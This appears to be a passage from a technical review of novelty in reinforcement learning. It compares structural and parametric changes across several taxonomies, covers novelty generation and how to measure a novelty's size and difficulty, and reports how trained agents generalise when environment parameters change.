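Whether a novelty is structural or parametric does not determine how much harm it does. A structural novelty can be harmless, like a new wall in a corner the agent never visits, and a parametric one can fundamentally change a game's incentives, as when Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, reorder the four payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

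### Who uses these labels

Researchers seldom use "structural" and "parametric" as a pair when writing about novelty. *NovelGym* (Goel et al.) lists "varying and conflicting interpretations of novelty" among the obstacles to evaluating agents properly. For example, researchers interpret the word "structural" in different ways.

Control engineers made a similar distinction decades earlier. An engineer who designs an autopilot may know the equations of flight but not the aircraft's exact mass, which depends on its fuel and cargo. Control theory calls this parametric uncertainty. The engineer may also have left the bending of the wings out of the equations, an omission called unmodelled dynamics. An adaptive controller can estimate the mass during the flight, but no estimate of the mass will add wing bending to the equations. The comparison with novelty is close but not exact, because the autopilot's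 model can be wrong from the first flight, without any change in the aircraft. The terms can also be confusing, because some control textbooks call parametric uncertainty "structured" and unmodelled dynamics "unstructured", nearly the opposite of what "structural novelty" suggests.

Kejriwal and Thomas contrast structural novelty with *distributional* novelty, the kind of change studied in research on concept drift and anomaly detection, where the statistics of a data stream shift. Structural novelty, they say, typically comes with few, discrete observations and is hard to treat purely quantitatively. This distinction is similar to the one between structural and parametric novelty, but not the same. A higher rent is parametric but has little to do with statistics, because it is a fixed sum. A biased die is both parametric and distributional, because it has the same six faces with new probabilities.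 Kejriwal and Thomas list the biased die under new *classes* of object, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether it belongs there.

The most influential use of "structural" comes from Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2020), which divides changes into four types by the part of the world they affect. Spatio-temporal transformations alter space itself and the fields that fill it, such as currents or light. Structural transformations alter the kinds of object in the world and their attributes. Process transformations alter how things behave over time, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Constraint transformations alter natural laws, goals and social norms.

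Langley's structural type is narrower than the working definition of a structural novelty because it leaves out new actions and new goals, but broader because it includes shifts in the values of existing attributes. In Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues apply the label "structural transformation" both to a new kind of floating pig and to a change in a physical property of the ordinary stone blocks. The change to the blocks could well involve only one number.

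The mismatch can reverse the meaning of a prediction. Langley suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that agents will recover more easily from changes to structures than from changes to processes. Langley is comparing new or altered objects with new or altered behaviour, and either can include parametric changes. A reader who knew only the common claim that structural novelties do the most damage would mistake the hypothesis for a flat contradiction of it.

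### How the taxonomies line up

Langley's four types and NovGrid's three axes can all include both structural and parametric novelties. NovGrid's first axis separates changes to objects from changes to how actions work. The second separates changes to a property of a single thing (unary) from changes to a relation between things (non-unary). The third concerns the best solutions to the task, which become longer after a barrier novelty, become shorter after a shortcut novelty, and stay the same length after a delta novelty.

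| Taxonomy and category | A parametric case | A structural case |
|---|---|---|
| Langley: spatio-temporal | Water currents get faster | Flat space becomes a sphere |
| Langley: structural | The values of an object's attribute shift | A new category of object appears |
| Langley: process | A vehicle's turning speed changes | Agents gain the ability to jump |
| Langley: constraint | A process gets a new temperature limit | A process starts to apply to other kinds of object |
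| NovGrid: object | The goal moves to another square | A different key opens the door |
| NovGrid: action | Each forward command covers two squares | Carrying an item changes how fast the agent moves |
| NovGrid: unary | The goal moves to another square | An unlocked door becomes locked and needs a key |
| NovGrid: non-unary | Each forward command covers two squares | A different key opens the door |
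| NovGrid: barrier | Actions start to fail at random | The door needs two keys |
| NovGrid: delta | A walking robot's thigh gets longer | A different key opens the door |
| NovGrid: shortcut | The agent can pick things up from two squares away | Lava becomes harmless |

The example of the longer thigh comes from Balloch, who applies NovGrid's terms to simulated robots and classifies both that change and the changed door key as delta novelties. The third axis can hardly match the distinction between structural and parametric, since it sorts novelties by their consequences, regardless of what the designer edited. Finding that agents struggle with barrier novelties would therefore not show whether structural or parametric changes caused the difficulty.

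The SAIL-ON programme revised its hierarchy several times. An early list had nine varieties, including one for capabilities and one for context. The final version has eight types in three groups, covering single entities (objects, agents and actions), multiple entities (relations and interactions) and complex phenomena (environment, goals and events). Holder and colleagues illustrate each type with a change to chess. The labels in the last column follow from the working definitions and are not theirs.

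| SAIL-ON type | Chess example | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns | Structural |
| Agents | The opponent adopts a new opening strategy | Parametric, if the opponent is described by its move probabilities |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Parametric |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | Parametric, since only the starting state differs |
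| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece removes the agent's piece | Structural |
| Environment | All pieces shift forward one square every three turns | Structural |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one of each type of piece | Structural |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | Structural |

Five of the eight examples are structural, but this reflects the choice of examples more than the types themselves. The definition of every type begins with "new classes, attributes, or representations". A new class is normally structural, a new attribute value may be parametric, and a new representation may only change the observation. For example, if captured pieces already returned after three turns and the delay rose to five, the change would still be an event novelty, but a parametric one. Swapping the rooks and bishops is also strictly parametric, because every piece moves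 as it always did, yet it would make much of a player's opening knowledge useless.

*RAPid-Learn* comes closer to the distinction because its definition of novelty mostly covers structural changes. However, Goel and colleagues add a column for dynamics when they describe their test novelties. That column could hold either kind, since a change in dynamics can be a new mechanism or a different parameter value in an existing one.

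### Any structural change can be rewritten as a number

The main objection to the distinction is that it describes how someone wrote the environment down, and not the environment. Take any original environment and any changed version of it. Give them the same states and actions by adding unused ones where necessary. Then introduce a switch, $b$, that is 0 for the old rules and 1 for the new ones:

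$$P_b(s' \mid s,a) = (1-b)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + b\,P'(s' \mid s,a)$$

The same parameter $b$ can also select the rewards and the starting states. Both environments then belong to one family, and the novelty is a change in $b$ from 0 to 1. For instance, a new wall between two squares becomes an on/off bit for the border between them. This works for any pair of environments, so every structural novelty is a parametric novelty in some larger family.

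Researchers routinely represent structural changes as parametric ones. A door that needs two keys is a standard example of a changed rule, but *NovGrid* represents it as a variable called NumKeys going from 1 to 2. *NovGrid* also keeps the number of actions fixed throughout an experiment, but it allows an action that did nothing before the novelty to do something after it. Including such unused actions from the start means that a new ability can be represented as a change in an existing action's effect.

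*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a context as whatever "seed, ID or parameter vector" specifies a task. It includes the Minecraft-like NovelGridworlds among its environments and classes the variations in it as a set of unordered contexts. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) likewise treats an entire layout of moss and lava tiles as the parameters of a level. Gospodinov and colleagues use one type of hidden variable both for a robot whose body mass changes and for a robot whose task switches between skills such as standing, running and flipping. Under the working definitions, the change in mass would be parametric and the change of task would be structural.

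A steady wind in CartPole is ambiguous in the same way. Boult and colleagues treat a horizontal force on the cart as one of the world's hidden parameters, so a wind only moves that parameter away from zero. The five-number formula has no such parameter, and adjusting $F$ cannot reproduce the wind's effect. With a push of 10 and a wind of 3 blowing to the right, the force on the cart is 13 when the agent pushes right and 7 when it pushes left, whereas the formula always gives both pushes the same strength. The wind is therefore structural in the five-number description, but parametric if the description includes the horizontal force as a sixth number. R- and T-transformations also depend on how the environment is described, as the two ways of writing the push force in T-SAL showed.

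The objection is correct but limited. Whether a novelty is structural depends on how we describe the two environments as well as on the environments themselves, so the claim that structural novelties are worse has no definite meaning until we choose a description.

However, writing the formula for $P_b$ requires knowing the novelty, because the formula contains $P'$, the rules after the change. By contrast, CartPole's equations already included gravity before anyone thought of changing it.

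The switch also carries very little information. The survey distinguishes between continuous factors, such as a friction coefficient, ordered discrete factors, such as the number of objects of some type, and unordered discrete factors, such as game modes. Small changes in gravity make small changes to the pole's next movement, so an agent that has experienced gravity of 10 and 14 has some basis for coping with 12. Experience of one game mode may not help an agent with another. Benjamins and colleagues make the related point that the random seed many games use to generate a level identifies that level completely but gives no information about what it is like.

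The variable $b$ can also take values between 0 and 1. At $b = 0.5$, the new wall blocks half of the agent's attempts to pass, so the family has intermediate members. These intermediate cases would help an agent only if it had trained with walls that block only some attempts.

### What depends on training

The range of environments an agent trained in often matters more than whether a change is labelled structural or parametric. A new wall is outside the experience of an agent trained in one maze, but it may not be a novelty at all for an agent trained in thousands of randomly generated mazes. Conversely, a number that never varies in training, such as gravity fixed at 9.8, is a parameter to people who can read the simulator's code but not to the agent.

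In the survey, the evaluator chooses separately for each factor how the training and test values relate. Training can use a single value, a small set or the entire range, and the test values can fall inside what training covered (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). The test gets harder as more factors require extrapolation. Training can also link factors, so that a test combines values the agent has seen individually but never together.

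A family can therefore be much smaller than the set of all possible vectors. In the moss and lava experiments, the target family contained only layouts in which the two tiles were related in opposite ways to the distance from the goal. A level with the same tiles scattered at random would lie outside the family, even though it would have the same variables and rules of movement.

Describing a novelty as a new context does not help the agent handle it. Hallak and colleagues propose a method for agents that face a small, known number of hidden contexts. The agent groups its past episodes into one model per context, explores at the start of each new episode to decide which model fits, and then acts on that model. Their performance guarantee requires that the agent has already observed every context often enough to model it. A novelty breaks that condition when it first appears, whether its designer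 describes it as a new rule or as a new value of the context variable $c$.

### What use the distinction still has

The labels "structural" and "parametric" remain useful if researchers fix the description of the environment before they choose the novelties. The natural candidate is the environment's own list of variables, objects, actions and rules before the change. That list excludes any switch added later to accommodate a particular novelty.

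Counts need a further convention because a simulator's code may already store them in variables like NumKeys, which makes changing them look parametric. It makes sense to classify such a change by what the number stands for. Going from one key to two is structural because it adds a condition that the agent must meet. Raising the slip probability from 0.1 to 0.3 is parametric because it only makes a familiar outcome more frequent.

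GNOME's dice novelty, which raises the number of dice from two to between three and five, is also structural under this convention because it adds objects and removes some previously possible moves. Boardwalk is two slots past Park Place, so a player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next turn, but with three or more dice the chance is zero.

Some novelties are borderline. One in NovGrid makes a deterministic world random by raising a slip probability from zero to a positive value. If the environment's description already included that probability, the form of the rule hasn't changed, but the agent can now encounter outcomes that were impossible before. An evaluator can defend calling this novelty either parametric or structural, as long as they choose the label before seeing the results.

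Once the description is fixed, the labels "structural" and "parametric" indicate what an agent would have to learn. Boult and colleagues suggest an adaptive version of their CartPole agent, which simulates each push a step ahead. The adaptive version would estimate the world's parameters from its observations and use the improved values in its simulation. That could handle a longer pole, or a wind if the simulation already had a term for one. If a block hit the pole, the agent could only revise its estimates of gravity, mass, length and force, and no combination of those would predict the next collision.

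## Why can nobody list all possible novelties?

An engineer can test a CartPole agent with gravity set to every whole number from 1 to 30 and be fairly confident about the values in between. But no range of numbers covers all the objects that might hit the pole or all the new rules that might govern the cart. Boult and colleagues argue that any method of generating novelties must leave some out. Researchers who design generators reply that a test needs only a good sample.

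### The incompleteness argument

A constructive theory of novelty, such as the one Langley outlines, describes possible worlds and the transformations that turn one into another. Whoever writes such a theory must decide what a world can contain and which transformations can alter it. Those decisions determine every world the theory can describe, no matter how many transformations are applied. Boult and colleagues therefore consider the result a closed world by definition, even if it is infinitely large. For example, a CartPole generator that can change any numerical value and add any number of blocks could run forever without producing a magnet.

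Boult and colleagues state without proof that nobody can list all possible novelties, but a standard argument from the theory of computation supports a version of this claim. Suppose a generator lists simulated environments $E_1, E_2, E_3, \dots$, each of which returns an observation after every action. A programmer can then write a new environment that, at step $n$, computes what $E_n$ would have returned after the same actions and returns something different. The new environment also returns an observation after every action, but it differs from every environment on the list. A generator could include every possible simulator by listing all possible computer code, but some of that code would freeze, and no general procedure can identify the code that doesn't.

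A similar distinction exists in the study of creativity. *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who calls an idea merely novel if the rules that generate familiar ideas could also have produced it, and creative if they could not. By that standard, even a generator that rewrites an environment's rules produces mere novelties, because its own rules stay the same. Molineaux and colleagues took the letters in "R-transformation" and "T-transformation" from a formal version of Boden's theory.

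### Testing with a sample

Dannenhauer and colleagues agree that the space of novelties is "too large to fully enumerate", but they think sampling it is enough to find novelty. They argue that a large space of transformations will contain changes people did not anticipate, since nobody can realistically foresee them all. Boult and colleagues could accept this, because they allow that a constructive model can be consistent with their definitions. Similarly, a teacher cannot set every possible addition problem but can use a few dozen random ones to test whether a pupil can add, though not whether the pupil can subtract.

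Dannenhauer and colleagues built a generator that takes a description of an environment in PDDL+, a planning language from which T-SAL borrows heavily, and applies one of 24 transformations to it. Like R-transformations, most of these add or remove something, and a few only change a number. The generator can then transform the new description again.

The number of possible edits depends on how many conditions the description can express:

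$$|C| = 2\,(3|F| + |P|)$$

$F$ is the set of quantities and $P$ the set of true-or-false facts. The 3 is there because a quantity can be less than, equal to or greater than some value, and the 2 because every condition has a negative version. A simple description of CartPole has the four quantities that the agent observes and no separate facts, so $|C| = 24$. To invent an action with two preconditions and two effects, the generator chooses two conditions out of 24 and then does the same for the effects:

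$$\binom{24}{2} \times \binom{24}{2} = 276 \times 276 = 76{,}176$$

Adding a fifth quantity, such as the push budget from the earlier T-SAL example, raises $|C|$ to 30 and the number of possible new actions to 189,225.

If gravity can take 100 values, there are only 99 ways to change it. When several parameters change together, there are far more possibilities, and CartPole's five parameters with 100 values each have ten billion combinations. But those combinations always have the same five dimensions, and nearby values usually produce similar motion, so an evaluator can learn a lot by testing the extremes and some points in between. Rule edits have no comparable order, and one edit can create something for the next to change. For instance, if one edit gives the agent a limited supply of pushes, another can refill that supply whenever the cart reaches the centre.

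Dannenhauer and colleagues add up the counts to get a lower bound for three problems from a 2018 planning competition, assuming two preconditions, two effects and 100 possible values for a number. A single transformation yields at least 42,794 new descriptions of Termes, 48,573 of Snake and 1,570,323 of Data Network. Two transformations in a row would yield roughly 2.4 billion for Snake.

These totals count descriptions rather than novelties. They leave out nested conditions, which would make the number infinite, but include edits that change nothing an agent could experience, such as a new type of object that no action or event involves. Allowing 200 values instead of 100 would also double some of the largest terms without adding a new kind of rule.

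### Filtering out useless changes

Many random edits would make poor tests, so Dannenhauer and colleagues define three filters. An agent has both a reason and an opportunity to learn about a change that passes all three.

| Filter | Requirement | A CartPole change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | At least one policy has a different expected score in the changed environment | A hidden second cart, which affects neither the first cart nor the score, gets a longer pole |
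| Noticeability | Some policy almost always leads to observations that it would almost never have led to before | The hidden cart's pole gets longer, and the score now depends on that cart |
| Controllability | Some policy beats the old best policy in the changed environment | A wind blows the pole over at once, whatever the agent does |

The controllability filter can reject a change that might make a trained agent fail. If gravity doubles in CartPole and the old best policy still keeps the pole up for the whole episode, no policy can do better, so the filter rejects the change. But a trained agent whose policy was slightly worse than the best might drop the pole. The CartPole experiments by Boult and colleagues suggest that the filter would reject many purely numerical changes.

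In practice, Dannenhauer and colleagues tested only for relevance. They generated 136 novelties for Data Network, fewer than one for every 11,000 descriptions in their lower bound. For each novelty, they made ten problems in which the altered action or event was possible from the start. A planning program made one plan from the new description and another from the old one, and they ran both in the changed environment. They counted the novelty as relevant if the two plans' costs differed on any of the ten problems, then repeated the comparison on the competition's own problems.

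All 136 novelties had some effect. The average cost in the original environment was 647. A few novelties made the problems trivial, a good number made them easier, many had a small effect, and a few made them slightly harder. Random rule changes were therefore mostly mild or helpful here, but a deep reinforcement learning agent may react differently from a planner working from a written description.

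In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) leave the rest of the filtering to a person. A developer describes the environment, generates about 100 novelties, picks a promising one, programs it into the simulator and tests it on a baseline agent. This takes two to four hours per novelty, not counting the time spent writing the description. Mistakes in the description carry over into the novelties. One description of Monopoly included an extra turn that the simulator did not have, so the generator produced extra-turn novelties that strayed too far from the original game.

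### Measuring the size of a novelty

If evaluators could measure how big a novelty is, they could at least sample small, medium and large ones. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes measuring how much an agent would have to edit its model of the environment. The ideal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ be the best solution that training could have produced, and $S_{\text{new}}$ the shortest one that performs well enough after the novelty. The difficulty of getting from one to the other is, in simplified notation,

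$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{K(S_{\text{new}} \mid S_{\text{old}})}{K(S_{\text{new}})}$$

The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces the new solution when given the old one. A ratio near 0 means a small edit to the old solution is enough, and a ratio near 1 means the old solution is almost useless.

No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so Alspector substitutes the length of a compressed description, $C$. One option for the representation edit distance (RED) is

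$$\mathrm{RED} = \frac{C(S_{\text{new}}) - C(S_{\text{old}})}{C(S_{\text{new}})}$$

If the compressed description grows from 900 bits to 1,000, RED is 0.1. But because RED depends on the difference in length, it can't detect a replacement of equal length. If the left and right pushes in CartPole swap effects, for example, the description stays the same length and RED is zero, yet a frozen policy that used to balance the pole would now push the wrong way at every step. Counting the edits directly would detect the swap, but the count would still be tiny.

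The answer also depends on the language used to describe the environment. Suppose an agent in a ten-by-ten grid world can move in four directions, and each move fails with probability 0.1. In a description made of rules, raising that probability to 0.3 changes one number, while adding a wall between two squares requires a new object and perhaps a new rule. A table describing the same world has a row for each of the 400 combinations of square and direction. Raising the failure probability changes 360 of those rows, all except the 40 where the edge of the grid already blocks the move, while adding the wall changes only two. The parametric novelty is therefore smaller than the structural one in the rule-based description, but 180 times larger in the table.

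Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, partly solves the problem of choosing a description language, because switching between general-purpose languages changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That constant hardly matters for a very long description, but it can be far larger than the description of a one-line novelty.

Agents may also represent the same environment differently. Alspector cites the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, as a reason to expect that a simple, accurate model often exists. But the effect also means that the same novelty may require a small edit to one agent's model and a large edit to another's. Alspector left testing the whole proposal to later experiments.

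### Predicting difficulty in advance

The SAIL-ON programme did not find a property that predicts how hard a novelty will be, although something other than size might. Holder and colleagues conclude that no clear set of independent variables determines a task's difficulty, which depends heavily on the agent's abilities. Even in CartPole, the look-ahead agent's robustness to changes in gravity and push force surprised Boult and colleagues. A steady sideways force did hurt the agent's performance, because it changed which way the agent should push.

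Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, explain part of the problem by separating complexity from difficulty. A boulder makes a maze more complex, but the task gets easier if the boulder blocks a wrong path. A big rock stops a robot vacuum cleaner but not a bulldozer.

They also describe measuring difficulty by finding the simplest agent that can cope. In a CartPole example, deep Q-networks trained at one strength of gravity and faced another in testing. The measure was the smallest number of layers a network needed to keep the pole up for 100 or 200 seconds. Better performance took more layers, more so when gravity increased than when it decreased. So even when only one number changes, the direction of the change can matter as well as its size. This approach also requires running agents in the changed environment, so it does not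 predict difficulty in advance. A follow-up, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), still presents such predictions as something a general measure could make possible.

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tried to predict the difficulty of 12 novelties in Angry Birds. They had 50 random agents play with and without each novelty and recorded the winning action sequences. Their difficulty score rises when a novelty leaves fewer winning sequences and when the new winning sequences differ more from the old ones. They then tested agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per novelty. Those agents passed 39% of levels with novelties rated easy, 39% of those rated medium and 22% of those rated hard.

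Across the 12 novelties, the correlation between the difficulty score and the change in the pass rate is about −0.70. It falls to about −0.26 without two extreme cases, one that lowered the pass rate by 35 percentage points and one that raised it by 20. The method also needs a working copy of the changed environment, so although it can help an evaluator grade a novelty, an engineer cannot use it to prepare for one that nobody has thought of.

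The difficulty of detecting a novelty may need its own measure. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) describes one for Angry Birds and checks it against human players, but the measure covers only novelties based on objects.

### Selection and secrecy in benchmarks

Without a reliable measure, designers often grade novelties by judgement. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) describe a simulated mission in which a fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missiles. They grade one novelty by the missiles' average range, with 50 km as easy, 55 km as medium and 60 km as hard. A missile launcher that turns out to be a decoy has no such scale unless the designers invent more parameters for it. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues also warn that SAIL-ON's eight types may not cover every novelty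 and that a higher level in the hierarchy is not necessarily harder to handle.

Designers also choose which novelties to keep. Chadwick and colleagues set aside those that would make the jet's mission easier. Bercasio and colleagues look for novelties that clearly raise or lower the baseline agent's score, and revise or discard the others. Their baseline agent won about 69% of normal Monopoly games. When players had to pay rent only if the property's owner was in jail, its win rate fell by 99.9%. In the shooting game VizDoom, another agent won 99.1% of normal games but no more than 52.6% under any of six selected novelties. The 136 novelties in Data Network, which nobody had picked by hand, mostly had small or helpful effects. Selection may not explain the whole contrast, because the environments and agents also differ, but it can clearly inflate the average effect.

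An evaluator who tests gravity can name the population of test values, such as all values between 5 and 20, but rule changes have no agreed population. A result such as "structural novelties halve an agent's score" therefore describes only the particular novelties tested. Evaluators can partly make up for this by publishing their generator, how they sampled from it and how many novelties they discarded.

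However, if evaluators publish the generator before the test, agent designers can train on its output. For this reason, SAIL-ON's firewall hid both the novelties and the methods for generating them. But secrecy does not help evaluators think of changes they would otherwise miss. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that true open-world tasks are those nobody has yet considered, even in simulation.

The secrecy was also incomplete. In the programme's final phase, agents had to classify novelties by the eight types, in a language that the agent and evaluation teams had agreed on. The agents' designers therefore knew the categories but not the specific changes. Evaluators could release each set of novelties after its test so that reviewers could check the results, but they would then need new ones for the next round.

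## How well do trained agents cope when only numbers change?

Researchers have tested trained agents after changing masses, lengths, friction, gravity and transition probabilities. The results range from no loss in performance to almost complete failure, and how far the new values are from those used in training explains only part of this variation.

### Inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early controlled comparison on six simulated control tasks, each in three versions. The default version keeps every parameter fixed, the moderate version draws new values for each episode from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from just outside that range. In HalfCheetah, for example, where a two-legged robot learns to run, motor power is 0.90 in the default version, 0.70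 to 1.10 in the moderate version, and 0.50 to 0.70 or 1.10 to 1.30 in the extreme version. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and then played 1,000 test episodes without further learning. Its score was the percentage of test episodes in which it reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres.

Packer and colleagues use three scores. The default score measures success when an agent trains and tests on the default version, and the interpolation score measures success when it trains and tests on the moderate version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of success in three tests: training on default and testing on moderate, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on moderate and testing on extreme. A single very bad result lowers this mean sharply. Only the extrapolation tests involve novelties, because in the others training has already covered the test values.

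These are the success rates for PPO, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Numbers varied | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push force, pole length, pole mass | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| MountainCar | Push force, car mass | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Acrobot | Length, mass and moment of inertia of the links | 87 | 73 | 65 |
| Pendulum | Length, mass | 0 | 32 | 0 |
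| HalfCheetah | Motor power, torso density, joint friction | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| Hopper | Motor power, torso density, joint friction | 86 | 40 | 10 |

HalfCheetah shows the pattern most clearly, as performance barely drops inside the training range but drops sharply outside it. PPO never learned the default Pendulum task, so its zeros there don't reflect the effect of novelty. A2C, another standard algorithm, did learn it and scored 100, 100 and 90. Values further from training can also be less harmful. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, scores were higher for extrapolation than for interpolation because much of the extreme range gives the car stronger pushes, which make the hill easier to climb.

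Agents trained only on the default version usually did considerably worse in the moderate version and worse still in the extreme one. Two broad bands of values are too few to tell whether failure set in gradually or at a threshold. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the moderate one and fail in the extreme one. PPO's average extrapolation score of 48%, compared with 78% in the default version, therefore does not estimate the effect of a typical numerical change.

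Benjamins and colleagues ran a finer test with *CARL* (2021), their library of adjustable environments. They trained an agent on the default Pendulum with soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They then multiplied one environment setting at a time by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2, without further training. The agent often performed much worse when they changed gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulator's time step. Changing the range of starting angles or starting speeds made no difference.

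How performance declined depended on which number changed. With maximum speed, the change was abrupt: results were poor below about 0.7 times the normal value and improved suddenly above it. With length, the decline was smoother, and both very short and very long pendulums were hard. So performance may hold steady and then collapse, even though theory can bound the lost value by the size of the change. Some of these settings may be hard or impossible for any agent.

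Benjamins and colleagues then varied CartPole's pole length together with the time between the agent's decisions. Agents trained across a range of both did fairly well inside that range and in fairly large areas outside it. The hardest cases combined long gaps between decisions with extreme pole lengths. But agents trained on only a narrow band of each number did not reliably handle new combinations, even ones between those they had trained on. When gravity and pole length varied together instead, agents without information about either number did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and length partly cancel out.

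### Noise in the transition probabilities

Training on varied conditions does not always help. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) compares the problem to tennis, where a player preparing for a windy outdoor match may learn the basic strokes better indoors.

They wrote simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids, which let them list every state and calculate every transition probability. They then added noise to those probabilities:

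$$T_\delta(s_i, a, s_j) = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the original probability that action $a$ leads from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$, and $|S|$ is the number of states. Each $\delta_{ij}$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a game with 1,000 states, a transition probability of 0.5 barely changes, while a previously impossible transition that draws a $\delta$ of 0.1 gets a probability of about 0.0001. A single state can have hundreds of these new transitions, though each is very rare.

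For each noisy game, one agent trained in the original game and another in the noisy one, and both then played the noisy game. There were 60 versions with different grids, noise levels and opponents: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The main agents used Q-learning and SARSA, two algorithms that store their values in a table instead of a neural network. Each trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

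On one Pac-Man grid, the agent trained in the noise-free game scored higher than the other agent at both noise levels, with both algorithms and two exploration methods. It generally matched or beat the other agent in Pong and Breakout but scored lower in some versions of Pac-Man, so the effect depends on the game.

Both agents still scored lower under high noise than under low noise, though two noise levels are too few to show whether the decline was gradual. The agents trained in the noisy game must have failed to find the best policy for it, since agents trained without noise outscored them there. Presumably the noise made learning harder.

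Bono and colleagues tried to explain these results by comparing what the two agents had explored. The share of state-action pairs that only one of the agents had tried was higher on average in the games where the noise-trained agent won. That would mean noise-free training works best when it takes the agent through much the same situations as the noisy game. However, they report positive correlations between that share and the noise-free agent's advantage (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong), while their explanation requires negative ones.

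The result is also limited as evidence about deep reinforcement learning. A supplementary test with deep Q-networks on Pac-Man gave consistent results, but it used only 50 agents, and every experiment used small games. The noise is also not purely parametric, because it lets ghosts reach places they could not reach under the original rules. The noise-free agents also did better when Bono and colleagues deliberately let ghosts teleport, which is closer to a rule change than a numerical one.

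### Domain randomisation

In robotics, training on varied numbers is standard practice. Engineers call it domain randomisation, and it works in four steps:

1. The engineers list the numbers they are unsure of, such as friction and mass, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of every simulated episode, the simulator draws a value from each range.
3. The agent trains across all these episodes, so training favours a policy that does well on average over the ranges.
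4. The engineers put the policy on the real robot, usually frozen, and rely on the true values being inside the ranges or close to them.

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes this procedure for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The simulator ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once, drew foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1, varied the body's mass and centre of mass, and pushed the robot at random. Randomising the numbers does not correct a simulator whose equations are wrong, and the researchers had significant difficulty moving from simulation to reality until they added a neural network that modelled how the real motors respond.

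A policy can become robust to parameter changes without working out the parameters' values. In HalfCheetah, Packer and colleagues noticed that agents trained on varied settings leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. This gait was slower but seemed to make the robot harder to trip.

Such a compromise lowers performance. Benjamins and colleagues show that if the best action in some state differs between two settings, no policy that depends only on the state can be optimal in both. To measure the loss, they trained one CartPole agent on 64 pole lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal length, and a separate specialist on each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes, even though it had trained on every length tested.

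Training on wider ranges prepares an agent for more values but tends to make the compromise worse. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which tests walking robots with a 15 kg load or with ground friction reduced to 0.25, treats overly cautious behaviour as an inherent drawback of a wide range. EPOpt, one attempt to do better, trains mainly on the worst-performing tenth of sampled episodes. In experiments by Packer and colleagues, it raised PPO's average extrapolation score from 48% to 59%, but when combined with A2C it usually failed to learn even the default tasks.

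### Inferring the hidden numbers

An agent that could work out the current values would not need to compromise. Suppose a CartPole agent pushes once while the pole is upright and at rest, and the pole then turns at 0.59 radians per second instead of the usual 0.29. Either a push of 20 instead of 10 or a pole of half the length would explain this. The agent can tell which from the cart's speed, which would be about 0.39 units per second after the stronger push and 0.20 with the shorter pole. If more numbers are unknown, the agent needs more observations, but it always knows which quantities to estimate.

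Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train a neural network to do this without telling it what gravity or friction is. Their system, DALI, adds the network to Dreamer, a model-based agent that practises inside its own world model. An encoder takes in the recent observations and actions, for example the last 50 steps, and compresses them into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A second network, $f$, uses that list to predict the next observation. Training reduces the squared error of its predictions:

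$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, z_t) \big\|^2$$

The current observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ do not reveal gravity, so the error falls if $z_t$ carries information about it. The world model also receives $z_t$, which lets the policy act differently under strong and weak gravity. After training, the policy can still adjust within an episode with the network's weights frozen, because $z_t$ changes.

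Röder and colleagues checked what the list contained in a task where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Changing one of its eight numbers made the world model simulate a ball on a shorter string under stronger gravity. The encoder had therefore learned real physical properties, although it had combined two of them in one number.

Domain randomisation and inference suit parametric novelties because the simulator's designers know in advance which quantities can vary and can generate examples across the whole range. The agent's inputs and actions stay the same, and training on some values usually helps it handle the values in between.

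Training agents to infer the changed values has not always helped. Packer and colleagues tested an earlier method, RL², in which a network with memory is meant to identify the current environment from its experience. Combined with A2C, it averaged 46% on the default tasks and 34% in extrapolation, while plain A2C scored 78% and 64%.

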